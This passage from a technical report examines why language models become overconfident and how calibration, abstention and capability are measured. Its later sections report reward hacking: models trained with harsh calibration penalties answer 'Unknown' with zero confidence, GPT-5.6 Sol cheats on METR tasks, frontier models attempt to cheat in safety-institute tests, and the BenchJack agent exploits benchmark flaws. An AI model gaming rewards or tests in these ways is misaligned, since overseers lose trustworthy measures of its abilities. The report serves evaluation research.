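Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake). A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. At 80%, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, and the model should answer.

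A developer can get the same effect by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores 0 and "I don't know" scores 0.3, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 30%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested such rewards in reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that scoring affects how often models guess.

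It is less clear that right-or-wrong scoring produces overconfidence. If a grader accepts both "30 September" and "30 September, but I'm only 30% sure", the model has an incentive to answer but none to sound certain. Nor does this scoring correct a model that already sounds too certain.

### Reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Rewarding correctness can have a more direct effect on the probability of an answer. Consider a group of questions that look alike to a model, where A is right 60% of the time and B is right 40% of the time. A calibrated text predictor gives A 60% and B 40%. If a model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is:

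0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

Answering A 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while always answering A gets 0.60. Accuracy improves by 8 points, but the model now gives A a probability of 100% when A is right only 60% of the time. A KL penalty slows this but doesn't prevent it. With β at 0.1, the difference of 0.2 in expected reward multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.1), or 7.4, which raises A's probability from 60% to about 92%.

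A person can sensibly always choose the likelier answer without becoming more certain of it. When a model does this, its probability of choosing A is no longer an estimate of whether A is right, so a tester who treats it as one will find the model overconfident.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that when training rewards only correctness, putting all the probability on a single response, including its reasoning, is one of the best solutions. They present this as proof that training produces that solution, but others can be equally good. If two lines of reasoning both lead to the right answer, a model that divides its responses between them also earns the full reward. In the example above, however, A is the only best choice, so the optimum is to give A all the probability.

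Ma and colleagues also measured confidence while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The model's average confidence on the AIME 2024 math problems rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence, which counts only cases where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose less, from 0.312 to 0.362, presumably because the model also became more accurate.

The training algorithm can cause overconfidence even when the reward favours honest probabilities. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict uncertain events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so the best strategy was to state the true probability. Standard GRPO still produced extreme predictions because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation.

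To see why, suppose an event happens 80% of the time, and half the predictions in a group are 80% while the other half are 95%. The table shows the advantage of predicting 95%.

| Outcome | How often | Advantage without division | Advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 80% | +0.09 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 20% | −0.69 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.07 | +0.6 |

Without the division, the rare but large loss outweighs the frequent small gain, so training discourages the exaggerated prediction. The division makes the gain and the loss equal in size, so the gain outweighs the loss because it is more frequent, and training encourages the exaggerated prediction.

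In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, GRPO moved predictions to 1% for events with a true probability below 50% and to 99% for those above 50%. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When Qwen3-4B predicted the results of gene-editing experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it, although accuracy was nearly the same (67% and 68%). Dr. GRPO omits the division, so it should avoid this problem too.

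Even without the division, GRPO can make models worse at giving their right answers higher probabilities than their wrong ones. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) found this in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, even though accuracy rose. They proved that GRPO's updates increase the average gap in log-probability per token between right and wrong answers, and that a larger average gap does not guarantee that the model ranks right answers above wrong ones more often.

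For example, suppose three pairs of right and wrong answers each have a gap of +0.1, so the right answer ranks higher in all three. If training changes the gaps to +1.0, −0.1 and −0.1, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.27, but two of the three pairs are now in the wrong order. The proof shows that this can happen, and the experiments showed that it did. The researchers' own method, CAPO, gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order. It improved the ranking by up to 15% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with accuracy comparable to or better than GRPO's.

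Xie and colleagues compared training methods more directly. They took Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning, and trained it on the same data in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made its confidence less reliable. The researchers attribute DPO's effect to its loss, which keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected answers. But the fine-tuning data included examples of the model judging its own answers, so the result does not show that ordinary imitation training alone restores calibration.

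When a model reasons before answering, part of its apparent overconfidence may come from measuring its confidence at the final answer token. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* finds that this token copies the decision the model has already reached in its reasoning. A model whose reasoning leads to A 60% of the time and to B 40% of the time could therefore give the final letter a probability near 100% in every response. Sampling many complete responses would reveal the 60/40 split.

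### Models are surer of their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed post-trained models a question and a possible answer, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked each model how confident it was that the answer was correct.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. On average, the probability of "true" rose by 0.16, the stated percentage by 18 points and the verbal label by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The increase in the stated percentage ranged from 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 points for Qwen3 30B.

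The researchers showed the models every option in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. The effect therefore comes from the answer's position in the conversation, not from any reasoning that produced it. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect raises confidence in the model's answers or lowers confidence in the user's, or which stage of training produced it. Confidence was generally closer to accuracy when the answer came from the user, so a tester who wants a more realistic estimate can present a model's answer as the user's before asking about confidence. This requires no retraining.

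### Does a different reward restore calibration?

If the reward is partly responsible for overconfidence, changing only the reward should reduce it. Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term, called the Brier score, penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the result. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.20 on average. If it states 60%, its average reward is 0.36, the highest possible with that chance of being right. An ordinary correctness reward would average 0.60 whatever confidence the model stated.

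Under RLCR, a model with probability p of being right does best by stating p as its confidence, which earns an average reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also benefits from answering more accurately. The researchers found that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration, while RLCR improved it with no reported loss of accuracy.

The size of the penalty matters. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with several versions of the reward. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions with some of the supporting documents removed, and the average reward for honestly stating a 30% chance of being right.

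| Reward | Average reward at 30% | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Minus the Brier score, no reward for correctness | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under all four rewards. With the doubled penalty, the model does better by giving such an answer than by trying whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy fell most, in relative terms, on the hard questions. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" and stated zero confidence. This is reward hacking, and a calibration test alone would miss it, because a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

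The RLCR reward avoids this problem. On a separate set of mathematics questions, the model trained with it was well calibrated, and its accuracy was within about one point of the correctness-only model's at each level of difficulty. The correctness-only model was the most overconfident. Rewards that penalised overconfidence less heavily generally led to more overconfident models, as Tan and colleagues had predicted. The training algorithm stayed the same while the reward changed, so these results are strong evidence that the reward influences stated confidence.

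The overconfidence is more likely to come from the starting model than from the correctness reward, which is the same at every level of stated confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three publicly available models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and general reasoning.

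| Further training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, general | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 34.4 | 45.4% | 46.9 |
| Correctness reward | 64.2% | 31.5 | 43.9% | 51.5 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 14.5 | 44.0% | 31.2 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 12.2 | 44.0% | 32.4 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 8.6 | 45.7% | 18.2 |

Most of the calibration error existed before the further training. The correctness reward reduced it slightly in mathematics, where accuracy rose, and increased it on general questions, where accuracy fell. RLCR more than halved the error in mathematics without reducing accuracy.

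Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, but they found that RLCR was noticeably less accurate than GRPO on AIME 2024. They argue that when a model is overconfident, updates that make it more accurate tend to raise its confidence further, so accuracy and calibration conflict. Their method, DCPO, rewards the reasoning for correctness and separately rewards the stated confidence for accuracy. In their tests, DCPO was as accurate as GRPO and 4.3% more accurate than RLCR, an advantage that did not appear in Wang, Luo and colleagues' comparison. The amount of accuracy lost to calibration training therefore seems to depend on the training setup and the tests, and the other experiments suggest that it can be small.

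RLCR did not fully restore calibration, partly because reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model outputs. If a model almost always outputs 95%, training can rarely reinforce 40% on a hard question, even though 40% would receive a higher reward. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a difficult mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

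CalibSFT addresses this with a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers have the model attempt each question 50 times and give each response a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the success rate is 0.4, so the target is 0.7 for right answers and 0.2 for wrong ones. This trains the model on a wide range of confidence values. Adding this stage before RLCR reduced the calibration error from 14.5 to 8.6 points in mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions, with the same reward in the reinforcement learning that followed.

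## Measuring overconfidence apart from accuracy

A model's confidence can exceed its accuracy by more when it gets few questions right, so a single score can easily mix overconfidence with lack of knowledge. Suppose model A assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right, while model B assigns 60% to each and gets 40 right. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 20 points in both models, but A gets 30 more questions right.

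### The mean gap

The simplest measure is the mean gap:

mean gap = average confidence − share of answers that are right

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for A and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for B. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one means underconfidence.

The gap between average confidence and accuracy can hide errors that cancel. If a model reports 90% confidence on half the questions and gets 60% of them right, then reports 50% on the other half and gets 80% right, its average confidence and accuracy are both 70%. The gap is zero, although the model's confidence is off by 30 points in each half.

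People show the same pattern in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, which compared people's and ChatGPT's estimates of their own quiz scores. On average, people predicted 17.96 right answers and gave 15.45, a gap of about 2.5. Individual predictions were typically off by more, 4.84 questions, because some people guessed too high and others too low. ChatGPT predicted 22.69 right answers on average and gave 16.30. After answering, it estimated 22.92, which was no better.

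### Expected calibration error and its bins

Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents most of this cancelling. A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The model in the last example has a mean gap of zero but an ECE of 0.30. Models A and B each use only one level of confidence, so their ECE equals their mean gap, 0.20. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

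The ECE depends on how confidence levels are grouped into bins. Suppose a model assigns 82% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and gets 35 right, then assigns 88% on another 50 and gets all of them right. With one bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is 0. With separate bins for 80–85% and 85–90%, confidence and accuracy differ by 12 points in each bin, so the ECE is 0.12.

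Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains few answers. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 70% by about 11 points on average, just by chance. With 1,000 answers the difference is about 1 point. These differences add up across bins, so a small test can make a perfectly calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

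A model can bring its expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If model A answered 70 of 100 questions correctly and gave 70% confidence each time, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence scores would not help a user identify the 30 wrong answers.

### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which the RLCR reward uses as a penalty, needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

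Model A: 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25

Model B: 0.4 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.6 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.064 + 0.216 = 0.28

The two models are equally overconfident, but B has the worse score. To find out why, a tester can group the answers by stated confidence and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + a(1 − a) − resolution

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the accuracy of the answers given at that confidence.
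- a is the model's overall accuracy, so a(1 − a) is the score the model would get by always stating that accuracy.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between the accuracy at each level of confidence and the overall accuracy. It is zero if the model always states the same confidence.

The table also includes a model C, which assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 50 questions and gets 45 right, and assigns 50% confidence to its answers on the other 50 and gets 25 right.

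| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| Mean gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| – calibration error | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| – a(1 − a) | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| – resolution | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Overconfidence adds 0.04 to the scores of both A and B. If A lowered its confidence to 70% and B to 40%, both would be perfectly calibrated, and their scores would fall to 0.21 and 0.24. The remaining difference of 0.03 comes from accuracy. C has the same accuracy as A, but its score is 0.08 lower. Half of that reduction comes from better calibration and half from assigning lower confidence to its less reliable answers.

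The middle term is an imperfect measure of knowledge because it is largest at 50% accuracy and falls toward 0% and 100%. A model that gets 10% of questions right has a middle term of 0.09, well below A's. If it stated 10% confidence each time, it would have a better Brier score than A or C despite being nearly useless. A tester should therefore always report accuracy beside the Brier score.

The calibration part also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Tan and colleagues define a "miscalibration penalty" as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence c when its true chance of being right is p. With the RLCR reward, this penalty is (c − p)², so it is the same whether the stated confidence is 20 points too high or too low.

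The Brier score squares errors, which also makes moderate miscalibration easy to miss. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether possible answers were correct, the ECE rose from 0.027 for the base model to 0.074 for the post-trained version without a chat template, but the Brier score rose only from 0.099 to 0.103.

### Whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

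The last row of the table measures discrimination using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 means confidence does not help tell them apart. A and B both score 0.5 because all their comparisons are ties.

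AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. If model C's confidence values were 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 50%, its AUROC would still be 0.74, but its mean gap would rise from 0 to 0.27. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still be severely overconfident. Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct, because a developer can replace each confidence value with the accuracy observed at that value. The same correction would not help identify mistakes made by A or B.

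### Ways to obtain a confidence value

All these measures require a confidence value for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Correctness is usually easy to judge when a question has a known answer. Testers can measure confidence with the three signals described earlier or with a fourth, agreement between the model's answers when it is asked the same question repeatedly.

Multiplying **token probabilities** to get the probability of a whole answer penalises long answers. Three tokens at 90% each give 0.73, and ten give 0.35. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product, for ten tokens) gives 0.90 in both cases, but it measures confidence in a typical token rather than in the whole answer.

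**Stated confidence numbers** work for almost any task and require only text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these numbers are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. The numbers also reflect both whether the model has internal information about its uncertainty and whether it expresses that information accurately.

**Agreement between repeated answers** is one measure of a model's confidence. If seven of ten attempts at a question give the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is counted as 70%. For free text, the evaluator must first group answers that mean the same thing.

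**Graded wording** gives the tester a label such as "very high" instead of a number, so the tester has to assign a number to each label to calculate a calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven labels evenly from 0 to 1, so "very high" counted as 100%. A model that said "very high" and was right 90% of the time would look overconfident by 10 points purely because of that choice. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the labels.

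The way a tester obtains a model's confidence can change how well calibrated the model appears. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B with its chat template, the ECE was 0.11 using either the probability of the answer's letter or the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether an answer was correct. It was 0.41 using stated percentages and 0.45 using graded labels. For Gemma 3 4B, the probability of "true" gave a worse ECE than graded labels, 0.65 against 0.55. Two models are therefore comparable only if the tester obtained their confidence in the same way.

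With an open model, a researcher can use all four methods. With a closed model, the researcher can use only what the company's interface returns, and many interfaces return no token probabilities or only those of the few most likely tokens. Stated numbers and graded wording are always available. Repeated answers usually are too, but they cost more and are informative only if the model's sampling is random enough for its answers to vary. Some interfaces don't let the researcher control this randomness.

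Text-based confidence is often the right thing to test in a product. Token probabilities are more useful for finding out what training changed inside a model.

Developers rarely publish any of these measures, so most public evidence comes from outside benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They describe this as an illustration rather than a complete survey.

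### Benchmarks that count wrong answers and abstentions separately

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Its developers suggested a score that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts a penalty for a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, adopted this score with a penalty of 1. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in areas including law, health and software. Models answer without search or other tools, and are instructed to answer only if confident because abstaining is better than being wrong.

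Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Three figures summarise the results:

accuracy = correct / all questions

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among a model's responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

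Under the threshold rule for guessing, a penalty of 1 makes it worthwhile to answer when the chance of being right is above 50%. But the instructions use only the word "confident" without giving a threshold, so two models with identical estimates of their own accuracy could abstain at different points. The index also gives 0 to a model that declines every question, a score that would have ranked fourth out of 36 models when the benchmark launched. No model came close to declining every question, and the most cautious one attempted 42% of them.

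Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with an index of 4.8, and scores have risen considerably since then. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which removed questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Subtracting its index from its accuracy shows that it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's index and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon gives fewer right answers than Fable but leads because it abstains more often.

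Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but is not among the top three by index, so it answered at most about half the questions correctly. A model may have a very low hallucination rate because it declines many questions it could have answered.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

A model that guesses instead of abstaining can raise both its accuracy and its number of errors. In the earlier example, two models could each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The one that guessed on the rest had 70% accuracy and 30 errors, while the one that abstained had 60% accuracy and no errors. The index reverses their ranking, with 40 for the model that guessed and 60 for the model that abstained.

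Actual models differed considerably in how often they abstained on the first version of the benchmark. The wrong-answer shares and hallucination rates in the table are calculated from the published accuracy and index.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Index | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 49% |
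| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |

Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy in the spring of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly less accurate, at 55%, but GPT-5.5's rate of wrong answers was 15 percentage points higher. The two models differ mainly in what they do when they don't know the answer.

Developers can change this behaviour without changing accuracy much. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed Gemini 3 Pro's score of 13 on the index mainly to its accuracy of about 53%. The model was wrong on about 40% of all questions, nearly twice the share for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

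The hallucination rate can rise even when a model gives fewer wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' earlier results, the rate rose from 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 73% for Claude Fable 5.1, while wrong answers fell from 31% to 24% of all questions. Fable answered many more questions correctly, which left fewer remaining, and it abstained on a smaller share of those. A user would receive fewer false answers from Fable overall, but would be less likely to get a warning when Fable lacked the answer. The shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses are therefore more informative than any one of the three summary figures.

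### The calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, takes the other approach and asks each model to state its confidence. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error, which is like ECE but squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more.

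When the test first appeared, models were less than 10% accurate and had calibration errors above 80%. The top entry on the current leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39%. Much of the drop in error could have happened without any improvement in how models state confidence. A model that always reported 90% confidence would have an error of 85 points at 5% accuracy and 35 points at 55% accuracy.

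Comparing models with the same accuracy removes this effect. The second entry on the leaderboard has an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the *Humanity's Last Exam* results from May 2026, has nearly the same accuracy, 46.4%, but a calibration error of 51%. The root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the first model's average confidence is at most about 67%. Accuracy can't explain the 31-point difference in calibration error, so the difference is good evidence that the models' stated confidence differs in quality.

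The absolute level of the error is harder to interpret because the organisers considered a question only if several leading models failed it. If a perfectly calibrated model claims 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, a benchmark built from only those 200 would make it look overconfident, with 80% confidence and 0% accuracy. The effect should be weaker for newer models that were not used in the selection, but they may make some of the same mistakes. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident, because confident correct answers are marked wrong. Scale Labs and the Center for AI Safety have continued to correct the questions for this reason.

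A model can have a low calibration error and still abstain poorly. The test gives no credit for "I don't know", and *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that calibration error measures only probability estimates made after answering. A model could invent an answer to every question, assign each one 5% confidence, and have a very low calibration error if about 5% of the answers were correct.

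### A case where confidence said little about correctness

A model's average confidence can match its average accuracy even if its confidence in a particular answer doesn't indicate whether that answer is correct. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gives an example from October 2026. Three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, wrote short answers to a question about happiness. Six language models were asked to match each answer to its author's age and gender, and to state their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. The youngest student's answer was the most formal and hedged, so stereotypes about age pointed to the wrong author.

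The first two columns of figures in the table cover only sessions in which the models were not told where the answers came from. The correlation between confidence and correctness also includes sessions with different introductions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
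| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

A small mean gap doesn't show that a model is more confident when it is right. GPT-5.6 Sol's gap was only about one point, but its confidence was no higher on right matches than on wrong ones. For Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, confidence was slightly higher on wrong matches. Sending only low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would therefore have been a poor way to catch these models' errors on this task. Only Claude Fable 5 had a significant positive correlation between confidence and correctness, and it was weak. Fable was also the most accurate model, but it was underconfident by 27 points.

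The study has severe limits as evidence about confidence in general. Its 3,225 scored responses concern only three short English texts on one topic. Lee also chose texts in which the obvious cues mislead, so a model whose confidence follows the strength of those cues will be most confident when it is wrong. On texts where the cues are reliable, the same model could show a positive correlation between confidence and accuracy.

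The statistics also overstate the precision because the correlations treat every match as independent. A model had to use each label once per session, so one mistake forced at least one more. The results for Fable (p = 0.032) and Gemini (p = 0.043) might not remain significant after a proper correction. DeepSeek's confidence had a standard deviation of only 5.2 points, so there was little variation to correlate with correctness. The correlation for GPT-5.6 Sol excludes the 15 sessions in which the model declined to answer. There was also no human comparison to show how difficult the task is.

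A similar result on ordinary exam questions makes the finding somewhat more plausible. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports no significant correlation for any of five models, with values between −0.09 and +0.18. Judging from the p values, each model answered only about 100 questions, too few to detect a weak relationship. Confidence may still be useful in other settings, but both studies are reasons to measure discrimination for each model and task instead of assuming it.

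### Matching the difficulty of the questions

A model's apparent overconfidence also depends on the questions. If a model always reports 80% confidence but gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, it is underconfident by 10 points on the easy questions and overconfident by 30 on the hard ones. Jackson and colleagues warn that their groupings of models by reliability may not hold for easier or harder questions.

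Question difficulty affects discrimination too. In the earlier table, suppose model C's first 50 questions are easy and its other 50 are hard. Its AUROC is 0.74 over all 100 but 0.5 within each half, because it states the same confidence for every question in a given half. Its confidence separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't show which of its answers to the hard questions are wrong. A test with a wide range of difficulty therefore tends to give a higher AUROC than one with a narrow range.

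Giving two models the same questions is necessary but may not be enough, since a question that is hard for one can be easy for the other. A tester can make the comparison fairer by having each model attempt every question several times, then choosing a group of questions for each model so that their success rates are similar. If both models succeed about half the time on their own groups, and one reports 90% confidence while the other reports 60%, the first is overconfident by 40 points and the second by 10. The difference can't be due to accuracy, which is the same in both groups.

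The tester should use one set of attempts to choose the groups and a fresh set to score them. Otherwise, a question on which the model was unlucky will look harder than it is, and the model's reasonable confidence will look excessive. If models can abstain, the tester should also record which questions each one declined, because a model that answers only the questions it finds easy takes an easier test than one that answers everything.

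## Building a suite that tells the faults apart from each other and from capability

A test suite has to measure capability before it can diagnose a fault, because a more capable model may also score higher, write longer answers and be more confident. Capability is hard to measure in a model that takes shortcuts, since the shortcuts raise its test scores.

### Three estimates of one model's capability

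In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task disallows. It detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate of the time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

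| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Each way of scoring cheating runs makes a different assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly, 30 fail honestly and 20 cheat. If it would have solved 8 of those 20 without the shortcut, its true success rate is 58%. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives 50%, because it assumes the model would have solved none of them, while counting them as successes gives 70%, because it assumes the model would have solved them all.

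Discarding them gives 50/80, or 62.5%. This assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded attempts as on the rest, but models often cheat on tasks they find hard, so the result will usually be too high. It would be too low for a model that cheated mainly on tasks it could easily do. Discarding attempts also left METR with no results for Sol on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

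METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, because the time-horizon test was inconclusive.

How cheating attempts are scored also matters for models that cheat less. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests at 14.1%. If all of those attempts had succeeded, counting them as successes instead of failures would have raised the model's score by 14 points.

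A better approach is to close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the assumption with a result. METR (2024) listed fixing and rerunning as one option in earlier guidance on failures with spurious causes. The tester should rerun every attempt at the affected task, including the honest ones. Suppose a model solves a task honestly in 50 of 100 attempts and cheats in the other 50 because it gets stuck. If the tester reruns only the 50 cheating attempts, about 25 succeed and the total rises to about 75%, because the model got a second chance only where it had failed. Rerunning all 100 gives the correct figure of about 50%.

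### Errors in the tests themselves

Closing one loophole may leave others open. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a coding agent that audits a benchmark by looking for ways to get the highest score without doing the tasks. It found 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. How many tasks a flaw affects matters more than the number of flaws, because one flaw that affects every task is enough to make the total score meaningless.

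The researchers then had another agent patch the benchmarks. Almost every patch stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack audited the patched versions, only four of the patches had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The others failed mostly because of basic design choices, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Three rounds of auditing and patching brought the share below 10% on the four better-designed benchmarks and to zero on two of them. A share of zero means only that BenchJack found no more exploits. The auditing and patching agents both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same flaws.

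BenchJack's results show what exploits a benchmark allows. A tester still has to measure, in each model's own runs, how often ordinary models use them.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a widely used set of 500 programming problems. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, mainly tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features the problem didn't mention.

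That is about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, close to the best reported score of 80.9%. The 59.4% does not apply to the other 362 problems. o3 solved those consistently, so their tests are unlikely to be too strict, but some could be too lenient, and an audit of failures would not find them.

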